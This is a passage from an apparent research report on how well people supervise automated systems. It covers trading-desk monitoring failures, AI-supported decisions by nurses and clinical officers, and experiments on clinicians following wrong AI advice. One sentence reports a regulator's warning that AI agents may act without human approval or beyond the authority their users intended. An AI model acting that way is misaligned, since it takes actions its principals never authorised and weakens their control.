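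Experience may have mattered more among the monitors. The algorithmic service desk, which normally watched orders from Citigroup's own traders, was on scheduled leave. Eight minutes before the order went through, it had handed its duties to the electronic execution desk, which mainly watched orders from outside clients. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders but did not act on them. While the market fell, its staff telephoned other trading desks and checked the news to find out why. They did not learn that Citigroup was responsible until a senior manager told them. A separate risk team had software that filtered out nearly all the alerts. The team sent an email about the remaining few, but only 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

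This resembles the sterling case, because the usual people were away and their replacements had less practice at that job. But the replacements weren't necessarily junior, and they had a poor system to work with. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, describes an earlier accident. In May 2018, the same electronic execution desk was handling a client's matching orders to buy and sell 3.5 million shares. An exchange rejected both orders for being too large. The desk noticed only the rejected purchase and resubmitted part of it, so Citigroup bought 2 million shares without selling any and lost $2.7 million. An experienced monitor would have had trouble too, because the monitoring system did not show that the orders belonged together or rank alerts by size, and the trader had not told the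 desk that the orders were linked.

In summarizing their reasons, both regulators concentrated on the missing block, the badly designed pop-up and the failed monitoring, and neither mentioned inexperience. The PRA considered these failings worse because it had repeatedly criticized Citigroup's trading controls since 2018. The regulators fined the firm about £61.6 million in total.

### Managers who cannot follow the algorithms

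The accidents at Knight and Citigroup involved fixed rules that somebody could in principle have read. The sociologist Christian Borch has studied trading firms for more than a decade, and much of his recent work concerns systems that learn their own rules.

Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, drew on 189 interviews and on fieldwork at a trading firm. They argue that in automated markets one event leads to the next with little time to intervene ("tight coupling"), and that the interactions are too complex for people to foresee. Knight's attempted repair illustrates both problems. The engineers had minutes to act, and going back to the old software, normally a sensible step, spread the fault.

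Borch wrote in ScienceNordic that firms often make teams of traders compete with each other, and that managers have trouble keeping track of the teams' algorithms. The team that wrote an algorithm then holds the real authority over it, and may have reasons to keep the details to itself.

Machine learning makes this worse, because the team may not know either. In 2020, BIS found that currency firms mostly used machine learning to tune algorithms between trades, not to make decisions during them. Borch's *Machine Learning, Knowledge Risk, and Principal-agent Problems in Automated Trading* used 213 interviews to compare systems built on human rules with systems that produce their own. People had little insight into how or why some of the learning systems arrived at their rules, which created new risks when markets changed dramatically. The University of Copenhagen, introducing Borch's book *Trading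 Beyond Understanding*, describes such systems as opaque "even to their designers".

A veteran trader may still recognize that the market has entered a state the trading system has never seen, and turn the system off. This takes a different skill from judging the system's individual trades, and the veteran has to be watching at the time. Experienced people may also know whom to call. Senior market participants interviewed for a British government project said that informal communication plays a critical role in dealing with outages (Foresight, *Structured interviews of computer based traders*). Such interviews are good evidence of how desks work, but they cannot show how often veterans catch faults that newer staff would miss.

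### Who may do this work

Regulators have tried to make sure that the people responsible for trading algorithms are competent. In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, has since January 2017 required certain algorithm designers to pass an exam and register as securities traders. The rule covers anyone primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic strategy for trading shares and some related securities, as well as those who supervise that work day to day. By requiring engineers to qualify as traders, FINRA in effect recognized that they had taken on authority that traders once held.

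The rule was not in force when Knight had its accident, and it probably wouldn't have helped. The technician might not have needed to register, because copying finished code to a server is not designing a strategy. Even if the technician had registered, passing an exam on markets would not have taught them which functions Knight had left on its servers.

European Union rules are broader. Since 2018, they have required firms to employ enough people with the skills and technical knowledge to manage, monitor and test their algorithms. Risk and compliance staff must understand algorithmic trading well enough to follow up automatic alerts, and they must have the authority to challenge the people running the algorithms. Firms must also have a "kill" function that can cancel all their outstanding orders. Requiring authority as well as knowledge is sensible, but the rules do not set a minimum number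 of years in the job.

Britain kept these requirements after leaving the EU, so they already applied to Citigroup in 2022. Even a firm with many qualified monitors can have the wrong ones on duty during a public holiday.

The rules also deal with firms one at a time. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* criticizes regulators for often assuming that a market failure can be traced to one faulty firm. The sterling crash fits that criticism well. Each bank could have met every staffing requirement in its main office while having cautious, less experienced people on duty in Asia, and the market would still have been short of buyers.

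Regulators have begun to consider AI agents that could do such work with less human involvement. FINRA's annual oversight report for 2026 warns that agents may act without a person's approval or go beyond the authority their users meant to give them. It adds that general-purpose agents may lack the specialist knowledge the industry's tasks require. If a firm uses one to place trades, both the agent and the person supervising it could therefore lack the necessary expertise.

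## Can less trained health workers take over decisions with AI support?

Medicine provides the strongest argument for letting less trained people decide with AI, because the alternative is often that no expert sees the patient. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa, compared with an average of 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. A nurse who makes somewhat more mistakes than a specialist could still give many patients much better care than they get now.

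So far, AI tools have transferred fewer decisions than this argument might suggest. Caring for a patient usually involves performing a procedure, interpreting the result and authorizing treatment, and a different person can do each. A nurse can scan a heart, a cardiologist can read the scan, and the patient's own doctor can prescribe the drugs. In three well-studied uses of AI, the decision to treat stayed with whoever had it before:

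| | Heart scans | Diabetic eye screening | Penda Health clinics, Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performs the procedure | Nurse, guided by AI | Ordinary clinic staff | Clinical officer |
| Interprets the result | Cardiologist | AI system | Clinical officer, with AI comments |
| Authorizes treatment | Doctor | Eye specialist | Clinical officer |
| Who goes to a specialist | A cardiologist reads every scan | Patients with a positive result | Patients the clinical officer refers |

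### Nurses who scan hearts

To scan a heart with ultrasound, the operator has to find a gap between the ribs and tilt a probe until the right slice of the heart appears. AI guidance software shows the operator which way to move the probe and records a clip once the image is good enough. Narang and colleagues (2021) gave such software to eight nurses with no ultrasound experience, who scanned 240 patients. Cardiologists judged the scans good enough in 98.8% of patients to assess the size and function of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, and to spot fluid around the heart. They judged the scans good enough to assess the size of the right ventricle in 92.5% of patients.

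*Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography* (Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) repeated this design with different software in New York and Bordeaux. The eight nurses had half a day of training and practiced on up to nine patients each. An expert also scanned every patient without the software, and five cardiologists assessed both sets of scans without knowing who had made them. All 240 of the nurses' scans were good enough for the same four assessments. The nurses did worse on a large vein that returns blood to the heart, which the cardiologists could assess in 78% of the nurses' scans and 98% of the experts'.

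Neither study included nurses scanning without AI, so neither can separate the effect of the software from that of the training. *Limited echocardiogram acquisition by novice clinicians aided with deep learning* (Kumar, Baum and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial that can. In it, 38 junior doctors borrowed portable scanners for two weeks, half of them with AI guidance. Of the 33 who took the final test, those who had used the guidance needed a median of 151 seconds for a five-view scan, compared with 267 seconds for the others. Their images also scored higher, at 15 out of 25 compared with 11. Everyone took the test on a different make of scanner from the one they had practiced with, which suggests that the guidance had taught its users something. But they all scanned the same person, so the trial provides little evidence about patients who are hard to scan.

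In all of these studies the software helped with the procedure, and cardiologists or other experienced doctors judged the images. In *AI-Augmented Point of Care Ultrasound in Intensive Care Unit Patients* (2025), however, AI also estimated how well the heart was pumping. Novices with two hours of training got images that the AI could use in 96% of scans. When the AI reported poor pumping, it was nearly always right, but it also rated some failing hearts as normal. A nurse could therefore call a specialist sooner after a bad result, but couldn't rely on a good result to rule out the need for one.

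These studies measured the quality of images or readings, not whether patients recovered better. The same is true of most research on AI-guided ultrasound, according to the review *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (2026).

### Eye screening without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, but doctors can usually prevent the blindness if the damage is found early. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye exams as often as they should. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorized IDx-DR, a system that examines photographs of the retina and reports whether the patient has more than mild disease. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorized in any field of medicine, meaning that no doctor checks its answer.

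*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. (Abràmoff founded the company that makes it.) Existing staff took the photographs after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took more detailed images of the same patients, which a specialist reading center graded. Among the 819 patients with usable results, the system caught 173 of the 198 who had the disease and wrongly flagged 65 of the 621 who did not. That is a d′ of about 2.4, better than the hypothetical expert with a d′ of 2 in the earlier example. The system also caught every case of the most advanced form of the disease. In previous studies that used the same grading standard, ophthalmologists examining patients' eyes directly caught 33% to 73% of cases.

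An error rate like this depends on how experts define the disease. IDx-DR 2.0, tested on images from patients in a Dutch diabetes program, caught 91% of the cases that needed referral under one set of grading criteria but only 68% under another, according to the review *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy*.

The main benefit may come from examining people who would otherwise have no exam. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (2024) reports a randomized trial of 164 patients aged 8 to 21. Half had an AI exam during their diabetes appointment, and the other half got a referral to an eye doctor and education about why the exam mattered. Everyone in the AI group completed an exam within six months, compared with 22% of the control group. Of the 25 patients with abnormal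 AI results, 16 saw an eye specialist. About 18 patients in the control group saw one, so the specialists' workload was similar, but the 16 from the AI group had already had an abnormal result.

A rough calculation shows how much attendance matters. If 100 patients have the disease, a system that detects 87% of cases finds 87 of them. If 64% of those then see a specialist, 56 get that far. If the clinic instead refers everyone and 22% go, at most 22 of the 100 reach a specialist, even if the specialist never misses anything. (The 87% comes from adults and the attendance figures from young people, so the real numbers would differ.)

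Clinic staff have gained very little authority here. They take the photographs, the AI system decides who needs a specialist, and the specialist decides on treatment. Legal responsibility has also partly moved to the manufacturer, which accepts liability by contract. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) calls this arrangement "innovative but exceptional".

Researchers have shown that AI screening is accurate and that more people complete it, but they have seldom measured whether it saves sight. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* (2026) notes that most of the evidence concerns diagnostic accuracy. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* argues that lasting reductions in blindness require an organized national program as well as a way to take pictures.

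### Clinical officers in Nairobi

Penda Health, a chain of private clinics in and around Nairobi, comes closest to letting less trained staff make whole treatment decisions with AI. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a supervised one-year internship. These officers diagnose and treat almost any condition. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model to check the clinician's notes as they type. It shows green if it finds no problem and yellow for a moderate concern, which the clinician can ignore. Red means a possible danger to the patient, and the clinician must read the alert before continuing. The clinician still makes every decision, including whether to refer, and remains fully responsible.

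*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. The researchers came from Penda and OpenAI, which both had an interest in the result. Independent doctors who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits. Part of that improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care, because the tool prompts clinicians to write down more and the reviewers saw only the notes. When Penda followed up by telephone, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

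The randomized trial by Agweyu and colleagues followed. It assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Six experienced family physicians judged the outcomes:

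| Outcome | With AI | Without AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% | 2.0% | No significant difference |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 patients | 17 patients | No significant difference |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | | | Odds 74% higher with AI |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | | | Odds 71% higher with AI |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but after adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower. The adjustment matters because the two groups were spread unevenly. One clinic, for example, had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the control group. The estimate is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could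 easily have missed a smaller benefit. Most patients in primary care get better anyway, so better decisions would change few outcomes within two weeks.

The clinical officers also often did not fully follow good advice, which limits how much a tool can help when less trained workers make the final decision. The physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The physicians thought the clinicians' decision about how far to follow the advice was unjustified in 72% of cases.

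Kenya already had clinical officers in charge before AI was introduced, because it had too few doctors. Both groups in the trial were clinical officers, and nobody compared them with physicians seeing similar patients. The trial therefore tests whether AI helps people who already have the authority, not whether a clinic could safely replace its doctors with clinical officers who use AI.

AI Consult can lead a health worker to pass a decision to someone more senior. Michigan Public (2026) described a Penda clinical officer named Njeri who heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She said that on any other day she would have missed the problem and sent the child home, and she credited AI Consult with helping her recognize a possible heart defect. She referred the infant to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment.

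### What happens to the difficult cases

These trials left out many difficult patients. Trost and colleagues excluded people with chest deformities that would make scanning hard, although most of the patients they included had known heart problems. The Penda trial excluded anyone who needed emergency care or an immediate referral on arrival. The authorization for IDx-DR covers only adults without a previous diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy. These limits are sensible for a new tool, but the published error rates no longer apply once a clinic uses it on everyone.

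Other patients are photographed but get no result. IDx-DR could not read the photographs of 33 patients, about 4% of those whom the reading center had graded. Ten of the 33 had the disease. If a clinic treated "insufficient image quality" as a negative result, the share of diseased patients it missed would rise from 13% to 17%. Patients with cataracts are particularly likely to need repeated attempts or drops to widen their pupils.

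A patient may also have a disease that the system was not built to find. IDx-DR did not flag six of the 11 people in the trial who had a sign of possible glaucoma, or 13 of the 26 who had signs of possible macular degeneration. An eye doctor looking for diabetic damage could have noticed these signs, but staff trained only to take the photographs could not. Because the task is narrow, its errors can be measured and staff can be trained in hours, but someone else still has to check for other diseases.

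Penda's clinicians, by contrast, do such broad work that no single error rate describes it. Agweyu and colleagues found no improvement in how clinicians handled antibiotics, malaria drugs, high blood pressure or childhood malnutrition, even though their notes improved overall. Penda had regular audits, peer review and feedback before the trial. A clinic without them might gain more from the tool or use it less carefully.

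All these arrangements depend on patients reaching an expert. The review *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* (2026) reports that in Rwanda, giving patients their AI-supported result immediately, rather than making them wait for people to grade the images, increased attendance at referral appointments from 39.6% to 51.5%. Nearly half the patients who got immediate results still did not go. In one primary care program described in *AI-Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* (Atta, 2026), 27.2% of patients needed a referral to ophthalmology. A region with too few eye doctors may find many more cases than it can treat.

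### Have hospitals moved decisions to less senior staff?

Health services moved work to less trained people long before AI. *Understanding the role and organization of health workers delivering non-communicable disease management* (2025), a review of care for long-term illness in low- and middle-income countries, found 41 articles on such transfers, most often from doctors to nurses. Morris and Westwood, in *Could AI support expansion of nurse roles?*, cite a Cochrane review that found nurses can safely deliver many aspects of hospital care that doctors traditionally provided. Morris and Westwood propose AI as a support for such roles, not as the reason they became possible. A hospital that gives nurses more authority today may therefore be responding to staff shortages, even if it also buys AI.

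The evidence that AI itself has caused such transfers is much weaker. *AI reshapes practice workflows without wide job cuts* reports a survey of medical practice leaders in which 71% said they used AI in at least some patient visits. Only 39% of those practices said it had reduced staff workload, and the examples were mostly tasks such as taking notes. Clinics have also been slow to adopt autonomous eye screening, although its maker reports that more than 1,000 have it. Sylvia (2024), in *AI imaging helps enhance early diabetic retinopathy detection and improve patient outcomes*, describes a study of the US records of 107 million patients that found little use of it despite a billing code introduced in 2021.

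Nurses interviewed for *Role reconstruction and competency requirements of emergency nurses* (2026) said they now spend less time sorting patients by hand and more time reviewing AI recommendations. They also described wider responsibilities and blurred boundaries between roles. This could be an early sign of authority moving to nurses, but interviews cannot show how many decisions moved or who used to make them.

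Nurses can lose authority as well. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a US hospital where an AI tool pushed nurses to follow a protocol that was wrong for a patient with damaged kidneys, even though they could see the evidence against it. The hospital said it regards AI as supporting its staff's judgment, not replacing it.

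## Does clinical experience protect against wrong AI advice?

The clinical officers in Nairobi often ignored good advice. An approver also has to reject bad advice, which is where experience ought to be most useful. Experiments in medicine suggest that experience helps in some tasks, but not enough to make an approver reliable. In the best-known experiment, very experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases with wrong advice wrong themselves.

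To test whether experience protects people, researchers recruit clinicians with different amounts of it and give them cases with known answers, along with AI advice that is sometimes deliberately wrong. They create the errors themselves because a real AI system's mistakes may be rare and may fall on hard cases that the clinicians would have got wrong anyway.

The most informative experiments also have clinicians judge cases without advice. Suppose a group is right 80% of the time with good advice and 40% with bad advice. If its members would have been right 75% of the time alone, the bad advice lowered their accuracy by 35 percentage points. If they would have been right only 45% of the time alone, it lowered their accuracy by 5 points, and most of the 40-point gap comes from the improvement with good advice. Some of the most cited studies lack this comparison.

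### Mammograms and brain scans

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists thought an AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had made up the system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

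| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists had an error rate of 55%, compared with 80% for the inexperienced ones. The moderately experienced did only slightly better than the inexperienced. When the suggestion was right, the three groups performed almost equally, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would have little idea which of its radiologists could catch a mistake.

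The inexperienced group departed from about 20% of the right suggestions and corrected about 20% of the wrong ones. In signal detection terms, that is a d′ of roughly zero. The same calculation gives about 0.2 for the moderately experienced and 0.8 for the very experienced. (These are low estimates, because they treat a radiologist who rejected a wrong suggestion but then chose another wrong category as having missed the error.)

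Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high. In practice, this error leads to unnecessary tests rather than a missed cancer.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias in medicine, but warns against applying the figures directly to practice because the system was simulated. The system was also wrong 30% of the time, which would be unusually bad for a real tool. All the radiologists saw suggestions for every mammogram, so the study doesn't show how well they would have done alone. A rating that is one category off also does not always change what happens to the patient.

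*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) describes a smaller study that included readings without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, or bulges in the brain's arteries, on 20 scans, once with AI markings and once without. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the count fell from 18 to 14. Very experienced readers gave that rating 19 times without AI and 19 times with it, so the false markings apparently did not sway them.

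These experts had an easier job than the ones reading mammograms. The AI pointed to a particular spot, and in the paper's examples that spot was a harmless variation in the shape of an artery, which a specialist can learn to recognize. A suggested category for a whole mammogram gives the reader nothing as specific to check. Even so, the very experienced readers failed to call the scan unremarkable in 11 of 30 readings, with or without AI.

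### Skin lesions

Experience also affects how much people gain from good advice. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) recruited 302 people from 41 countries, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists. Participants sorted images of skin lesions into seven diagnoses, first alone and then with help from a neural network. The network was right about 80% of the time on a standard test, a good result in 2020. When it displayed a probability for each diagnosis, participants' accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%.

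The least experienced participants gained the most from AI advice, and changed their first diagnosis in 26% of cases, compared with 15% for experts. But experience explained only about 3% of the variation in individual gains (correlation −0.18). Experts benefited only when they were unsure, which the researchers inferred from how long they took to answer. When they were confident, they were usually right already. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (2024), a meta-analysis of 12 studies, likewise found that dermatologists improved least with AI and non-dermatologists most.

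Tschandl and colleagues then tested 155 people with faulty advice. Wherever the network ranked the correct diagnosis first, the researchers switched its probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis ranked first instead. Compared with working alone, the median person had gained 9.5 percentage points with ordinary advice but lost 6.3 points with faulty advice. People at every level of experience did worse with the faulty advice, including those with more than ten years of practice.

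Random wrong diagnoses misled even experts, which is surprising because they should be easier to spot than plausible ones. Confidence gave experts some protection. When the unaltered network disagreed with an expert's first diagnosis, the expert switched 30% of the time if confident and 54% if not. The least experienced participants tended to switch even when they were confident.

### Specialists and other doctors

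Specialists can be more accurate than other doctors and still lose as much accuracy when the advice is wrong. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor diagnosed eight patients from an X-ray and a short description, with correct advice for six and wrong advice for two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI system.

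| | Radiologists | Other doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on both cases with wrong advice | 28% | 42% |
| Right on both cases with wrong advice | 28% | 17% |
| Right on half or fewer of all eight cases | 3% | 28% |

The remaining doctors got one of the two cases right. On average, when the advice was wrong, radiologists were wrong about 50% of the time and other doctors about 62% of the time, so specialist training cut errors by about a fifth. Radiologists were also more accurate when the advice was right, but wrong advice lowered accuracy by a similar amount in both groups. Radiologists did about 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other doctors did about 38% better.

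Radiologists also rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from AI, yet they relied on it just as much. An approver who expresses skepticism about AI may therefore still rely on its advice.

The radiologists with more years of experience diagnosed cases more accurately. But nothing the researchers measured, including years of experience, significantly predicted which doctors the wrong advice would mislead. Each doctor received only two pieces of wrong advice, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

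### A large study that found no effect of experience

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) examined how 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI. The radiologists estimated the probability of 15 findings, such as a collapsed lung, and the researchers measured how far each estimate was from the true value on a scale of 0 to 100. The study used the AI's real errors rather than planted ones.

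AI made some radiologists' estimates about 1.3 points worse on average and others' about 1.4 points better. Years of experience, specialist training in chest imaging, and familiarity with AI tools did not predict which radiologists would benefit, either separately or combined.

Radiologists' skill without AI didn't reliably predict how much AI helped them either, although many people expect weaker doctors to gain most. Yu and colleagues show that a study can easily find this pattern by mistake if it uses the same X-rays to measure both skill and improvement. A radiologist who has bad luck with a set of X-rays will probably do better on the same set next time, even if the AI contributes nothing, and the improvement will be wrongly credited to the AI. When Yu and colleagues used separate sets, the apparent link between low skill and large gains was no longer statistically significant.

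Yu and colleagues studied a different question from Dratsch and colleagues, so the two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. Yu and colleagues measured the average effect of AI advice that was mostly good. When the AI was off by less than 20 points, as it was in more than 176,000 readings, radiologists' estimates improved by 0.7 points. When it was off by more than 80, as it was in only 371 readings, their estimates got 17 points worse. Experience could make a large difference to how people handle such rare errors and still hardly affect the average.

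Based on the mammogram figures, if 30% of the AI's suggestions were wrong, very experienced radiologists would be right about 71% of the time overall and inexperienced ones about 62%, a lead of 9 or 10 points. If only 1% were wrong and the radiologists responded to right and wrong suggestions as before, the lead would shrink to about 3 points, nearly all of it from cases where the suggestion was right. A manager comparing overall accuracy could reasonably conclude that an inexperienced radiologist is good enough, even though that radiologist would miss four in five of the AI's errors.

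In the study by Yu and colleagues, radiologists who performed better without AI generally also performed better with it. An organization that wants accurate decisions therefore has a reason to choose skilled people, even if AI affects them in much the same way as it affects everyone else.

### Trials with language models

The experiments described so far used earlier kinds of AI or made-up advice, not language models. A language model can give reasons for its answer, and a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis might be harder to reject. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible, but the studies it covers did not test it directly.

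*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest trial of wrong advice from a language model. In it, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, a model now well behind the best ones. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

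Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received errors in three of six cases. Their top diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the second group. Because the second group's averages include three cases without errors, the drop in scores and accuracy on the flawed cases was probably about twice the difference between the groups. If the second group did as well as the first on the error-free cases, its top diagnosis was right only about 62% of the time on the flawed ones.

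*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, describes a trial in which doctors who had taken a course on AI could choose whether to use AI recommendations. About 70% used them. The course evidently did not prevent automation bias. It may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison. The trial shows that doctors can follow wrong advice even after learning about AI, but the published summary does not compare doctors by clinical experience, so it is unclear whether years of practice would have helped them.

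*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) compares radiology residents (doctors training in the specialty) with different levels of experience. The residents received a language model's estimates of breast cancer risk. On cancer cases, misleading estimates cut the accuracy of early-stage residents nearly in half. Advanced residents who had completed a breast imaging rotation did about as well with misleading estimates as with good ones. They chose the right management in 88% of cancer cases with good estimates and 96% with misleading ones, a difference that may well be due to chance.

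This result is much more encouraging than the mammogram experiment's, and the advanced residents were still trainees. A period of practice at the exact task may protect people more than a long career does. But the advanced residents had also spent longer in training, so the study can't separate the effect of practicing the task from that of general training.

Language models that give good advice seem to help less experienced doctors most, as older systems did with skin lesions. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (2026) reports that with such support, non-specialists' correct treatment decisions for stroke rose from 60% to 85%, and junior specialists' from 67% to 83%. Expert specialists did not improve significantly, probably because they were already close to the maximum. The doctors who gain most from good advice may also lose most from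 bad advice, and a trial in which the advice is mostly good will show only the gain. A hospital that takes such a trial as a reason to let non-specialists decide might therefore overlook this risk.

Most randomized trials have used written cases or structured tasks, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026). In a real consultation, a doctor also chooses which questions to ask, so an early wrong suggestion could influence what the doctor finds out.

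### Why the studies disagree

Findings from other studies are also mixed. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) found nine studies in which AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts by similar amounts, six in which it helped non-experts more, and two in which it helped experts more. An earlier version, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (2025), counted four studies in which experts followed AI recommendations less often than novices, and seven that found no clear relationship.

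Some of this comes from differences in design:

| Study | How it measured experience | Where the wrong advice came from |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Three levels of experience among radiologists | Researchers chose wrong categories for 12 of 40 mammograms |
| Tschandl and colleagues | Years of using a skin microscope | Researchers moved a random wrong diagnosis to the top |
| Gaube and colleagues | Radiologists compared with other doctors | Human experts wrote wrong advice for 2 of 8 cases |
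| Yu and colleagues | Years, chest specialty and familiarity with AI | The AI's own errors, few of them large |

When people see the advice probably matters too. Tschandl and colleagues had participants commit to a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so they had an opinion to defend. Gaube and colleagues presented the advice along with the X-ray. The gap between good and faulty advice in the Tschandl study was roughly 16 percentage points, much smaller than the 37 to 60 points in the mammogram experiment, though the tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

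Years of service are also a poor measure of skill at a particular task, as Choudhry and colleagues' review of doctors' performance suggested. To address this, Tschandl and colleagues gave people short tests to check that their skills matched their reported experience. Yu and colleagues divided their radiologists at six years in practice, but someone with seven years may differ little from someone with five. Studies that compare trained professionals with students are more likely to find a difference. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), for example, incorrect AI feedback reduced students' accuracy by 9.6% and qualified radiographers' by 4.3%.

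Rejecting more AI advice can make decisions worse. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) studied doctors examining Barrett's esophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases, they disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first diagnosis even though the AI's suggestion was also correct. An approver who behaved this way would have a high false-alarm rate but would still score very well in a study that measured only how often approvers rejected wrong advice.

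Experience does not always have this drawback. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (2025) tested medical students and primary care doctors on ear infections. It used an index of automation bias, where values above 1 mean that the AI misleads people toward wrong diagnoses. The index was 1.4 for students and 0.9 for doctors with at least 11 years of experience. The experienced doctors were also less likely to stick with their own mistakes when the AI was right.

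### Why experts follow wrong advice

Researchers had studied automation bias long before these systems existed. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research, much of it from aviation, on people who supervise automated systems or use automated advice. They found automation bias in both novices and experts, and concluded that training or instructions could not prevent it. They also found that simple practice did not overcome complacency, meaning insufficient checking of an automated system.

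They explain both problems mainly in terms of attention. When a system is usually right, people give less attention to the information they would need to check it, especially if they have other things to do. This usually causes no harm, so they have little reason to change. Sometimes they look at the contradictory evidence but do not take it in. Expertise helps a person recognize more in an X-ray, but it doesn't guarantee that they will examine the relevant part carefully after a machine has given an answer.

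The X-ray experiment fits this account. Wrong advice was especially harmful in two cases where the disease lay in places doctors are known to overlook, behind the heart and at the top of the lungs. A radiologist who looked there could have found it. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the advice may have led doctors to look for evidence that confirmed it instead of examining the whole image.

Clinicians can also make mistakes when an AI withholds its prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested 259 clinicians on treatment decisions for patients with acute respiratory failure. Inaccurate AI predictions made their decisions significantly worse. Withholding those predictions restored some of the lost accuracy, but made clinicians more likely to undertreat patients who needed help. This increase occurred only among clinicians who had not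 used AI before, so experience with AI may protect against some errors that medical experience does not.

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether practicing physicians could learn from patient outcomes that an AI system was wrong. The system classified fictitious patients as more or less sensitive to a treatment, but both groups responded equally well. The physicians treated a series of patients and saw the results, yet they still had trouble learning that the classification was wrong. People may therefore work with a faulty system for years without learning when to overrule it.

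## Do experts lose their skill, and do beginners fail to gain it, when AI does the work?

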